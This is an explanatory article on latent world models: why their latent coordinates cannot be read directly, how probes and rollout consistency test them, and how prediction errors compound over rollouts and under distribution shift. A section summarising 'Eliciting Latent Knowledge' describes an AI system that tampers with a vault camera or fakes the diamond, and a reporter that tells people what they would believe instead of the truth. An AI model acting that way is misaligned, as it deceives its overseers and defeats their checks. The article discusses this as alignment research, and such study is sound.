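# Latent World Models: Why They Are Hard to Inspect and Where Their Predictions Fail

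## What a latent world model is and what it means to inspect one

A world model is a learned model of how an environment changes over time and how an agent's actions affect that change. An agent can use one to compare actions by predicting their results before acting. Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms hold "working models" of the physical world in their minds. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the current version of the idea to David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who showed in 2018 that an agent could train entirely inside simulations produced by a neural network. Researchers now use the term for very different systems, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict.

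A latent world model compresses what an agent has observed, often camera images, into a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers, called the latent state (or simply the latent), and predicts how that vector will change. This saves a great deal of computation, but it also causes two difficulties that recur in research on these models. The numbers have no labels, so a person cannot easily tell what they represent. The predictions can also go wrong on unfamiliar inputs or over long stretches of time without any outward sign.

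### The parts

A latent world model needs two components. The encoder is a network that turns the observations so far, o, into a latent state, z = h(o). The latent dynamics is a learned function that takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state, z' = f(z, a). Many models add other networks, called heads, that take the latent state as input. A decoder turns it back into a picture, a reward head predicts the score that the task awards at each step, and a value head predicts the sum of future scores.

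A rollout is a chain of predictions in which each predicted latent state becomes the input for the next step, and its horizon is the number of steps. One-step error is the error of a single prediction made from a correct starting state. Compounding error is the growth of error along a rollout, which happens because each step after the first starts from a state that is already wrong.

The planner is a search procedure that proposes many sequences of actions, computes a rollout for each, scores the results and concentrates its next proposals around the best sequences. The agent then carries out only the first action or the first few, observes the world again and replans. Engineers call this model-predictive control. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses it partly because prediction errors accumulate as the horizon grows, and replanning starts the next rollout from a new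 observation.

### A sliding puck

Consider a puck on a table, filmed from above. It has a position x and a velocity v, and drag slows it. If γ is the drag coefficient and Δt the time between frames, one step of free sliding gives

v' = v · exp(−γΔt)  and  x' = x + v · (1 − exp(−γΔt)) / γ.

*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same law for gliding objects in PokeWorld, a simulated environment where a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. With γ = 0.5 per second and ten frames a second, the puck keeps about 95.1% of its velocity from one frame to the next. If it is released at 1 metre per second, it glides 2 metres before it stops.

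An encoder can tell where the puck is from one frame. Working out the velocity takes two frames, and working out the drag takes three, because drag appears only in the ratio of one velocity to the next. A model therefore needs some access to the past, either in the encoder or in a memory that the latent dynamics can use.

Suppose training has produced latent dynamics that keep 96% of the puck's velocity per step instead of the correct 95.1%. The one-step error is under 1%, small enough to pass most tests, but after twenty steps the predicted puck is moving 20% too fast.

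Suppose the planner must choose a single push that brings the puck to rest on a mark 3 metres away. The correct launch speed is 1.5 metres per second. Using rollouts with the slightly wrong drag, the planner chooses about 1.22, and the real puck stops about 55 centimetres short. The agent can correct this error only if it is allowed to push again. Replanning can then remove much of the error, because the camera will show the puck slowing too soon.

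### What the models learn to predict

Latent world models differ most in their training targets, and the targets affect what ends up in the latent state.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which learns to reconstruct its input, predict the reward and predict its own next latent state. Its latent state must hold enough to redraw the scene, including the puck's position and the pattern of the table. A separate network learns to choose actions by training on 16-step rollouts, then acts on its own without searching over rollouts. The world model's errors can still affect the agent's behaviour, but through this training.

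TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) has no decoder. It learns to predict reward, value and the latent state that its encoder will produce from the next observation, and it plans by searching over rollouts. Hansen and colleagues wanted a model that predicts the outcomes of actions, and they argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and does not necessarily help control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, still ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control.

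In the puck example, suppose the task scores only where the puck will come to rest. That position is a single number, x + v/γ. It stays constant while the puck glides, and a given push changes it by a fixed amount. A latent state holding only this number could meet all three training targets perfectly, but nobody could recover the puck's current position or velocity from it.

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) learn by predicting only latent states. With this objective alone, training can collapse, meaning that the encoder maps every image to the same vector, which makes prediction perfect but useless. LeWorldModel, a small JEPA with 15 million parameters, prevents this with a second loss term that pushes the latent states towards a Gaussian distribution. To plan, it encodes a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose rollout ends close to that vector. Assran, Bardes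 and colleagues (2025) built the much larger *V-JEPA 2* by training a video encoder on more than a million hours of footage, freezing it, and then training a 300-million-parameter predictor on a small amount of robot data to learn the effects of actions.

The last group generates observations. *Recovered or Memorized?* (Francisco, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples that other researchers have probed on Atari games, IRIS and DIAMOND. IRIS is a transformer that works with discrete tokens, as a language model does, and DIAMOND is a diffusion model, which produces a frame by removing noise from it in stages. Large video generators such as OpenAI's Sora are related. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) excludes video generators from its definition of a latent world model, though the tools for examining the two kinds of model overlap.

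### No picture to check

When a model has a decoder, a person can look at what it predicts. If the puck passes through the edge of the table in the fifteenth predicted frame, anyone can see the error. TD-MPC2 and the JEPAs have no decoder, so their prediction is a vector that can only be compared with other vectors in the model. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) calls this a structural gap, because designing a JEPA not to generate pixels also removes the usual way of checking its predictions by eye.

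One can train a decoder afterwards, as Maes and colleagues did for LeWorldModel. They recovered recognisable scenes from 192 numbers, though some finer details, such as the angle of the robot's gripper, were partly lost. Liu objects that an attached generative network has learned things of its own. A decoder trained on thousands of images of round blue pucks will tend to draw a round blue puck whatever the latent state contains, and the viewer cannot tell which of the two networks supplied the detail. This objection seems right for sharpness and texture but weaker for position, because the decoder can't guess where a particular puck is from its training images alone.

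Researchers disagree about whether models should reconstruct images. Yann LeCun, who proposed the JEPA approach, argues that reconstruction wastes capacity on irrelevant visual detail. The Shanghai team accept that exact pixels should not be the final goal, but they value reconstruction as a way to find what a compressed representation has lost. They also warn that a video generator can produce realistic futures and still be an unreliable simulator for control. A realistic image is therefore weak evidence about quantities that no single frame shows, such as drag.

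### Why anyone wants to look

People want to inspect these models mainly because agents act on their predictions. If a planner selects an action because its rollout ended well, an engineer who could read the rollout could, in principle, object before the robot moved. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* that engineers usually cannot map a latent state onto pose or velocity. That rules out many classical control methods, as well as proofs about which physical states a system can reach.

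Some proposals for AI safety depend on a world model that people can check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that high-risk systems come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from a world model, a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof relative to the model. The paper grades world models by how much safety each would give. A trained black-box simulator, which is roughly what a latent world model is today, is at Level 1 of 5, and causal models that human experts have fully audited are at Level 3. The model's accuracy limits how much safety the proof can guarantee. In the paper's simple example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1%, the guarantee for a fifty-step plan is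 about 60%.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction but concedes that they remain hard to construct. The British research agency ARIA built a programme on this proposal. But in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann judged timely international agreement on such a "gatekeeper" less likely than before and moved money towards general tools for formal verification. The programme still includes runtime checks of whether incoming observations fit the mathematical model of the system's environment.

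### Three questions for an inspector

The question "Does the model understand drag?" is too vague to test, so researchers ask narrower ones. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

A quantity is readable if a probe can recover it from the latent state. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a known quantity, such as velocity, from latent states while keeping the world model frozen. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the latent numbers. If the latent state held x + v and x − v, where x is position and v is velocity, a linear probe could recover the velocity exactly, as half the difference. If it held x and v³, a linear probe would do worse, but a nonlinear one could still succeed. Such rearrangements are expected because training alone does not fix what each coordinate means. Identifiability is the study of when the data and training objective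 determine the latent variables, up to a stated set of harmless changes.

The usual score for a probe is R², the share of a quantity's variance that the prediction explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true value, ŷ the probe's prediction and ȳ the average. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and on new data the score can fall below 0. A flexible probe may also find patterns by luck, so careful studies add a shuffled-label control: they train the same probe after scrambling which true value belongs to which latent state. Whatever accuracy remains owes nothing to the latent state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, for example, test their probes on complete episodes held back from training, and report the error as a percentage of the error under shuffling. On that scale a result near 100% means the probe found nothing.

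A model uses a quantity if changing its value changes the model's predictions in the way it changes the real outcome. Tan and colleagues measure this with a ratio of slopes. For the puck, one would take many episodes with different drag, measure how steeply the predicted glide distance falls as drag rises, and divide by how steeply the true distance falls. A ratio of 1 means the predictions depend on drag as the physics does, and 0 means they don't depend on it. Drag may be readable by a probe but have no influence on the predictions, or it may influence them in a form that no linear probe can extract.

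Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a model faithful if it meets two conditions. First, predicting from an encoded state must give the same latent state as encoding what actually happens next. Second, two different physical states must never share a latent state. They test the first condition, whether rollouts follow the real dynamics, with latent rollout consistency (LRC), the R² between the latent states that a rollout predicts and those that the encoder infers from what actually happened. A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon.

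LRC should be used together with probes, because each can miss a failure that the other detects. The one-number latent state for the puck, x + v/γ, would get a perfect LRC score even though the velocity can't be recovered from it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider deliberately produced the reverse failure in a simulated task where a cart must swing up a pole and balance it. They used the true physical state as the latent state and added noise to the true dynamics. Probes still scored an R² of 1, while LRC and the agent's reward fell together.

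### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

The results of all these tests are specific to the data used. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the inputs, actions or dynamics present when the model is used. Inputs that differ in this way are called out of distribution. Different kinds of shift strain different parts of a model.

A shift in appearance, such as a puck painted red or a moved lamp, changes how the scene looks but not its physics. The latent dynamics could still be right, but the encoder may map the puck to an unusual latent state. A shift in actions means pushes that are harder, or timed differently, than any in the training data. Planners tend to cause this shift because they search through untried action sequences. In a shift in dynamics, the puck looks the same but the table has been waxed, so γ is lower. Even if the model encodes the puck's position and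 velocity perfectly, it will predict that the puck stops too early, unless it can infer the new drag from recent frames. New combinations are harder to notice because each element is familiar. For example, the training data might contain heavy pucks on ice and light pucks on felt, and the model might then encounter a heavy puck on felt.

Outside the laboratory, changes in appearance and changes in physical behaviour often occur together. A wet table, for example, looks darker and drags less. Experiments can separate the two. Maes and colleagues changed an object's colour partway through a sequence, or moved the object abruptly to a random place, and measured the error in LeWorldModel's subsequent predictions. The jump raised the error significantly in all three environments tested, while the colour change raised it less, and not significantly. This is some evidence that the model's predictions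 depend more on where things are than on how they look, although a sudden jump is a much cruder disturbance than a slight reduction in drag.

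## Why training does not fix the meaning of latent coordinates

In a trained model of the sliding puck, a single coordinate of the latent state need not represent position, velocity or any other named quantity. Training adjusts the model until its predictions are right, and many different latent states support exactly the same predictions.

### Re-labelling the latent state

Take a model with encoder h, latent dynamics f and decoder d, and suppose it predicts perfectly. Choose any invertible map φ from latent vectors to latent vectors, and build a second model whose latent state is w = φ(z):

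encoder: φ(h(o));  dynamics: φ(f(φ⁻¹(w), a));  decoder: d(φ⁻¹(w)).

At each step the second model undoes φ, applies the first model's dynamics and applies φ again. Each φ cancels with the inverse at the start of the next step, so after n steps the latent state is φ(zₙ). The second model's decoder undoes φ and produces the same image as the first model's. Reward and value heads can undo φ in the same way. The two models have equal loss on observations and rewards for any dataset, so collecting more data does not help choose between them.

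For the puck, start with the latent state (x, v) and rotate it by 45 degrees, so that p = (x + v)/√2 and q = (v − x)/√2. With the same drag and frame rate as before, the original dynamics are x' = x + 0.098v and v' = 0.951v. In the new coordinates they become

p' = 1.024p + 0.024q  and  q' = −0.073p + 0.927q.

A puck released from x = 0 at 1 metre per second starts at (p, q) = (0.707, 0.707) and moves to (0.742, 0.604) after one step. The decoder computes (p − q)/√2 and correctly draws the puck 9.8 centimetres along. Each coordinate mixes position and velocity, and none of the four coefficients that update them equals 0.951, the fraction of its velocity that the puck keeps after a step of drag. However, 0.951 is an eigenvalue of the matrix those coefficients form, and it remains one under any invertible linear change of coordinates. An inspector can therefore sometimes find how fast something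 in the model decays without being able to say which coordinate it is.

The map φ may also be nonlinear. In their cart-and-pole experiments, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the true state through an invertible nonlinear mixture before giving it to the planner. Linear probes then did poorly even though the dynamics were exact, while nonlinear probes still had an R² of 1.

In practice, some re-labellings are more likely than others, because a network of limited size cannot implement every φ and the optimiser reaches some solutions more easily than others. But neither constraint is defined in terms of physical units such as metres or seconds, so neither fixes what a latent coordinate means.

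### Measuring the loss in latent space

A JEPA has no decoder to undo φ. Its loss is the squared distance between a predicted latent state and an encoded one, so a map that changes distances usually changes the loss. For example, shrinking every latent vector to a tenth of its length cuts the loss to a hundredth without improving the predictions. The Gaussian regulariser in LeWorldModel prevents this by fixing the spread of the latent states.

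Rotating the latent space, along with its dynamics, changes neither term of the loss, because rotations preserve distances and a standard Gaussian is the same in every direction. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a true state s that follows s' = As + Ba + noise. For any orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), an encoder that outputs Qs, paired with the dynamics QAQᵀz + QBa, reaches the same minimum loss. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Gaussian density depends only on a vector's length, so no regulariser computed only from the distribution of latent states can detect a rotation. *SplitJEPA* (2026) adds that a rotation can mix a block of variables that should stay constant with a block that should vary.

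Some nonlinear maps also preserve the Gaussian. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gives an example that rotates each point about the origin by an angle that grows with the point's distance from it. This twists the points into a spiral but leaves their distribution unchanged, so the regulariser cannot exclude the map. The distance term can exclude it, because the map separates states that were close together.

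The remaining rotation matters much more to an inspector than to a planner. Klindt and colleagues prove that if costs don't change under rotation, planning in rotated coordinates gives the same actions at the same cost. LeWorldModel's planning score meets this condition because it is a distance between two latent states. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the inspector's problem with a household robot that must slide a cup without moving a knife. If the latent state holds the sum and difference of the two positions, each divided by √2, then raising one coordinate by 1 moves both objects by about 0.7. An engineer who edits that coordinate to test the cup also moves the knife, and an alarm set on it responds to both objects.

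### When a rotation is all that remains

Klindt and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, training leaves nothing worse than a rotation. They study LeJEPA, the training method from which LeWorldModel takes its regulariser. The true state consists of N independent standard Gaussian variables, and each follows

s' = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) · η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much carries over from one step to the next. An unknown nonlinear process turns the state into observations. The encoder must output a standard Gaussian vector of the same dimension N, and training minimises the expected squared distance between successive latent states. That distance is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and it reaches this bound only if z = Qs for some orthogonal Q.

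A curved function of the true state is harder to predict than a linear one. When the spread of the latent states is fixed, keeping successive states close means making them as correlated as possible. A linear function of the true state has a correlation of ρ between one step and the next, its quadratic counterpart ρ² and its cubic counterpart ρ³. With ρ = 0.9 these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, so any curvature in the encoder lowers the correlation. In simulations that met the assumptions, linear recovery of the true state had an R² above 0.999 with up to 2,048 variables.

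Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. Among worlds with independent variables, unchanging statistics and additive noise, this guarantee holds only for the Gaussian distribution. They then tested control data from Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm. When they sampled joint angles from a Gaussian process, R² reached 0.95. With trajectories from a trained agent, a linear function of the true angles never explained more than half the variance of the latent state. Predicting the angles linearly from the latent state worked better, with an R² of about 0.8 for each joint at the best frame spacing, but at a spacing of one frame the second joint's angle could not be predicted linearly at all.

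The sliding puck breaks several of these assumptions too. Its next position depends on its velocity, so the two variables do not evolve independently. The table's edges limit its position, while a Gaussian distribution has no limits. A single frame hides the velocity, so the observation does not determine the state. Klindt and colleagues argue that the guarantee weakens gradually, and they prove a bound on the recovery error. But that bound still assumes a Gaussian world. It covers an encoder that has not quite reached the optimum, but not data that violate the assumptions.

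The objective in the theorem also differs from the one that world models use. LeJEPA compares successive latent states directly, whereas a world model puts a learned predictor between them. A sufficiently flexible predictor could absorb a nonlinear distortion of the encoder, much as a decoder absorbs φ. This did not happen in a test with eight variables, where recovery was 0.989 without a predictor and 0.988 with a nonlinear one, but Klindt and colleagues have no proof of recovery when a predictor is used.

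### What actions add

Zhang and colleagues analyze a model with a predictor and actions, assuming linear dynamics with Gaussian noise. They prove that, under two conditions, both the state and the effect of actions can be recovered up to one shared rotation.

The guarantee requires that no curved function of one variable be more predictable than another variable. Suppose a slow variable has 95% of its variance predictable one step ahead and a fast one has 80%. A curved function of the slow variable can then be about 90% predictable (0.95²), which is more than the fast variable, so the guarantee fails. Real scenes often combine slow and fast quantities, so this condition seems easy to violate.

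The other condition is that actions must vary even when the state is the same. If a finger in the training data always pushes the puck by a fixed rule based on its position, a model can attribute the whole effect of the push to the position. It will fit the data perfectly and still be wrong about every other push, including those a planner needs it to predict. When actions vary only a little, a model with a small training error can still have an error on untried actions that grows in inverse proportion to that variation.

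Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, found a related failure in a synthetic system of four objects and three irrelevant variables. A model that had to select the one variable where the action entered the system chose an irrelevant variable in every test case. They then ran the simulator twice from the same saved state, once with the action and once without, and trained the model on which variable responded first. After this training, the model located the action correctly in 99.95% of cases. However, its prediction error was slightly higher than that of two models with no mechanism for locating the action, so anyone choosing the model with the lowest prediction error would have rejected it.

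Actions can in principle remove the rotation too. In *I Act Therefore I Am*, Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) prove that each latent coordinate can match exactly one true variable, up to the order of the variables and an invertible one-dimensional map, such as a change of units or cubing. The proof requires that the observation determine the state and that the training objective reward keeping information as well as predicting. For a state with d variables, it also requires 2d + 1 actions whose effects on the transition probabilities differ enough, so two variables need five actions. Intuitively, a mixture of two variables can't respond to all these actions as a single variable would if the actions are varied enough.

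In the Gaussian version that Liu and colleagues use, this requirement holds only if actions change how noisy the outcome is as well as its average. A hard shove and a gentle nudge may differ in this way, but there is no guarantee that the actions in a robot's logs do. In simulations, recovery was worse when actions affected only the average or only the noise. Hiding parts of the observation lowered the average correlation between true variables and their matched coordinates from 0.96 to 0.53.

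Liu and colleagues also tested PLDM, an existing JEPA-style model, on OGB, a simulated control environment. A nonlinear probe recovered the state from the model with an R² of 0.989, but the average correlation between single coordinates and true variables was only 0.485. A good probe score therefore does not show that a model represents each variable in a separate coordinate. Even random features can score well on some linear probes.

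Zheng and colleagues remove the rotation without using actions. Each latent variable affects a set of observed variables, which they call its footprint. Mixing two latents gives both of them the combined footprint, so the method searches for the rotation with the sparsest dependence between latents and observations. If all footprints differ and no effects cancel, the result matches the true variables up to order and sign. The method also works on already trained models, which would suit an inspector. Raw pixels look like a hard case, though. If a puck can go anywhere on the table, its left-right and up-down positions both affect every pixel it can reach, so they have the same footprint.

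Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that current models fail to recover the dynamics of even very simple tasks, and they suggest a mismatch in either the theory's assumptions or the numerical implementations. The theorems give sufficient conditions for recovery but do not establish that any particular trained model meets them.

### Labels and the questions nobody can label

Even a perfect separation into variables does not show what each variable represents. Training with state labels can tie chosen coordinates to quantities that people have measured. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask what happens with facts that people cannot check.

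"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building in which an AI system operates machinery to protect a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and a search picks a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the resulting video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form, even though the video does not show it.

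Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a network that takes the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on scenes they fully understand. Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts, for example by looking up what occupies each location and checking where the diamond is. A human simulator takes the forecast video and works out what a person watching it would believe. Both answer every training question correctly, so their loss is identical. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person watching it, and in those cases nobody can provide the correct label. If the labellers make occasional mistakes, the human simulator gets a lower loss than the direct translator, because it copies those mistakes.

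The same ambiguity affects ordinary probes. A probe trained on normal footage to predict the puck's position might recover where the puck is or where it appears in the image. These two positions can differ if someone tapes a photograph of the table over the lens.

Christiano and colleagues look for a counterexample to each of several replies. A person could operate the vault, try to deceive other people and then label the scene truthfully. But a reporter could fit those labels by simulating a more careful human who checks every trick a person could think of, and it would still miss tricks that rely on physics no person understands. AI assistants could extend human understanding until it covers those tricks. That might take far more computation than training the predictor did, since a network can learn to predict something without anyone being able to explain it. Imitative generalisation would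 search directly for the changes to a person's picture of the world that most improve their predictions. But the best picture might not include "diamond" or "robber", and then the person could no longer answer the question. Other proposals keep the same data and try to make training prefer the translator among reporters with equal loss, for instance by favouring simple ones. Christiano and colleagues find counterexamples to these as well.

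This is a worst-case argument, so a counterexample only has to be possible. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter training would find. Part of the question can be tested in a simulator, where the true state is available even when the camera is covered. Passing such a test would be encouraging, but it would not settle cases that have no simulator and no label.

### Recovering a model from choices

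One way around the problem is to study an agent's choices instead of its latent state. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, even if its designers never gave it one. *General agents contain world models*, a later version of the paper, describes how to extract that model.

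The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which state it is in, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives a goal made of up to n steps in sequence, possibly with alternatives, and its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. Let P be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. From the agent's choices alone, one can then compute an estimate P̂ with

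|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.3 and δ is 10%, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and about 0.02 for goals of 1,001.

The procedure offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a certain push moves the puck from square A to square B 30% of the time. The agent must make that push from A a hundred times, and for each value of r, its first action commits it to betting that the puck will land in B either at most r times or more than r times. "More than r" is the better bet until r reaches 30, when "at most r" becomes better. An optimal agent switches bets there, which reveals the probability. An imperfect agent switches less precisely, which is why the bound includes δ.

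Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, yet the recovered probabilities were accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals. They also prove that nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from the choices of agents that optimize only for the next step. The recovered probabilities can also be wrong for rare transitions, because an imperfect agent need not have learned them.

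Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent only partly observes. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, also treat partial observability, assuming that the environment can restart. They recover a model of how observations follow one another rather than the hidden state behind them.

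The result is less helpful for reading a latent state than its title suggests. The questioner has to name the states A and B before asking anything, so the labels come from outside the agent. The recovered table of probabilities does not show where in the network the information sits. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem does not show whether the agent uses the model, for example to plan. Two agents whose latent states differ by a re-labelling φ, with everything downstream adjusted to match, would make the same choices, including on every bet.

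## How errors grow over a chain of predictions and away from the training data

A world model with a tiny one-step error can produce a useless fifty-step rollout. How quickly the error grows depends on how much each step amplifies the error from earlier steps, and a short calculation gives an upper bound on the accumulated error.

### The bound

Let e(k) be the distance between the predicted latent state and the correct one after k steps. The next step carries this error forward and adds a new one. We can separate the two by also applying the latent dynamics to the correct state. The result differs from the model's prediction only because of the earlier error, and it differs from the correct next state by a one-step error. The total error, e(k+1), is at most the sum of these two distances.

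Suppose the one-step error never exceeds ε. The Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states under the same action. Then

e(k+1) ≤ L · e(k) + ε.

Starting from a correct state, e(1) is at most ε, e(2) at most ε(1 + L), and after H steps

e(H) ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) derives the bound in this form for latent world models. With ε = 0.01 it gives these values:

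| L | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.98 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

At L = 0.9, old errors fade as fast as new ones arrive, so a longer horizon adds almost nothing to the error bound. At L = 1.1, halving the horizon from 50 steps to 25 cuts the bound by a factor of twelve. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (Bhand and Joshi, 2026) adds a term, L^H · e(0), to account for the encoder's error in the starting state. Over 50 steps, this term grows to 117 times the starting error at L = 1.1 and shrinks to half a percent of it at L = 0.9.

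This bound is the tightest possible without further assumptions. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) gives an example where the error equals the bound. The true system multiplies a single number by K at each step, and the model does the same but always adds a small constant. The model's errors are all in the same direction. If their directions were random, they would partly cancel, and at L = 1 the typical error after 50 steps would be about 0.07 instead of 0.5.

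### Where the bound is far too high

Suppose a model has the puck's physics exactly right but its encoder overestimates the velocity by δ. Drag shrinks the velocity error along with the velocity, so the position error grows more and more slowly and never exceeds δ/γ. With γ = 0.5 per second, a velocity error of 0.1 metres per second puts the predicted resting place at most 20 centimetres off.

The bound is much more pessimistic. With position in metres and velocity in metres per second, the puck's L is about 1.031, because a velocity error hardly shrinks in one step and also creates a position error. Over 200 steps, the bound allows the starting error to grow about 480-fold, while the real error roughly doubles. The calculation incorrectly assumes that the error points in the worst possible direction at every step.

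L also depends on the choice of coordinates. If the latent state holds the puck's resting place, x + v/γ, and its velocity, then L is exactly 1, because the resting place stays constant as the puck glides and the velocity shrinks. Training does not determine the coordinates, so two models with identical predictions can have different values of L. Even in these coordinates, new errors at each step can still add up, because errors in position do not shrink over time.

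In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained networks on linear systems with three variables and found that the system's stability had the largest effect on how prediction error grew. The error soon levelled off when the eigenvalues, which determine a linear system's long-run growth, were well below 1. Predictions quickly got worse with eigenvalues near 1, and the error grew too fast to plot with eigenvalues above 1.

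*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) tests the bound more severely, in worlds made of connected items such as software agents and the tools they call. It estimates a growth factor from the network's shape and the model's weights. When all 50 items were connected to each other, the factor was about 225 per step, yet the error after 32 steps was the smallest among seven kinds of network, and none of three training runs diverged. In networks where a few items hold most of the connections, the factor was only 24, but all three runs diverged. A large L therefore doesn't reliably predict a bad rollout, though an L below 1 does rule out runaway growth as long as the error added at each step stays within ε.

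### Where errors really multiply

A pole balanced upright amplifies errors in the way the bound allows. For a one-metre pole with its mass at the top, a small error in the tilt doubles about every 0.22 seconds, so an error of 0.01 degrees grows to 2.6 degrees after two seconds. Making the initial error ten times smaller extends useful prediction by only another 0.7 seconds, so a better model helps much less than observing the pole again.

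Small differences also grow in chaotic systems, such as the weather, until the prediction is no better than a randomly chosen state. The error then stops growing, though the bound keeps rising. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) argues that L above 1 is normal in chaotic systems and in tasks where a robot touches objects.

Bhand and Joshi measured the stretching in small trained models. They took pairs of latent states, rolled both forward for 20 steps under the same actions, and compared the distance between them before and after. For videos of drifting handwritten digits, a training term that rewards consistent predictions over many steps cut the expansion from about 5 to about 1 (at the 95th percentile of pairs) and halved the prediction error. For a simulated pendulum, it cut the expansion only from 2.5 to 1.7. For a cart balancing a pole, the expansion stayed near 3, although the prediction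 error fell.

Forcing L below 1 everywhere would be a mistake, because a model that shrinks every difference must be wrong about an upright pole, where small differences in angle grow. Asadi and colleagues capped the weights of their models, which also limited L, and then trained agents inside them. An intermediate cap gave the best results on both cart-pole and pendulum tasks, which this problem may explain.

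### Chains of events

Some predictions are either right or wrong, such as whether a robot will get a drawer open, and the next steps depend on the outcome. If each prediction in a chain of 50 is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, then all 50 are right with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

This multiplication is also exact without independence if 0.99 is the chance that a link is right given that every earlier link was right. Usually, though, 0.99 is an average over many situations, and the share of fully correct chains can then be anywhere from 50% to 99%, depending on how the errors cluster. It is 99% if the model gets everything wrong in 1% of scenes and everything right in the rest, and 50% if no scene contains more than one error.

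The effect of a single wrong prediction also varies. Suppose the real puck grazes a post on the table and the predicted puck just misses it. The two pucks head off in different directions, and the model's later predictions, such as which edge the puck hits and whether it knocks over a cup, describe a different course of events. No finite L describes the collision well, because an arbitrarily small difference in position decides which way the puck goes. But if the table slopes into one corner, both pucks end up there and the missed collision hardly matters.

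*LongForcing* (2026), a study of video generators, uses a formula that allows for recovery. Let b be the chance that a rollout is currently in a degraded state, a the chance of entering one from a good state, and η the chance of recovering. Then the chance one step later is

b' = (1 − b) · a + b · (1 − η).

If a rollout has a 1% chance of degrading at each step (a = 0.01) and cannot recover, 39% of rollouts are degraded after 50 steps, and eventually all of them will be. If a degraded rollout instead has a 10% chance of recovering at each step, the degraded share levels off at about 9%.

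*LongForcing* also proves that checking short stretches of a rollout can't establish that the whole rollout is right. For example, three coin flips could follow a rule where the third lands heads exactly when the first two match, or one where it lands heads exactly when they differ. Under either rule, any two neighbouring flips look like independent fair coins, but no sequence of three flips is possible under both.

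### How drift and unfamiliar inputs feed each other

So far ε has been a fixed number. *Predictive but Not Plannable* requires this bound to hold throughout the region the rollout visits. Engineers measure one-step error on states from held-out data and usually report an average instead of a maximum. A rollout starts among such states, but each error moves it a little further away, to latent states that may not correspond to any image the encoder has processed. The one-step error there is unknown and probably larger. Compounding error thus creates distribution shift inside the model even when the outside world has not changed.

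A small extension of the bound gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose the one-step error is 0.01 on familiar states and rises by 0.2 for each unit of distance from the correct path. If the true system has L = 0.9, then

e(k+1) ≤ 0.9 · e(k) + 0.01 + 0.2 · e(k) = 1.1 · e(k) + 0.01.

After 50 steps, the upper bound on the error is 11.6 instead of 0.1. The environment damps errors, but the model's growing inaccuracy outweighs this damping.

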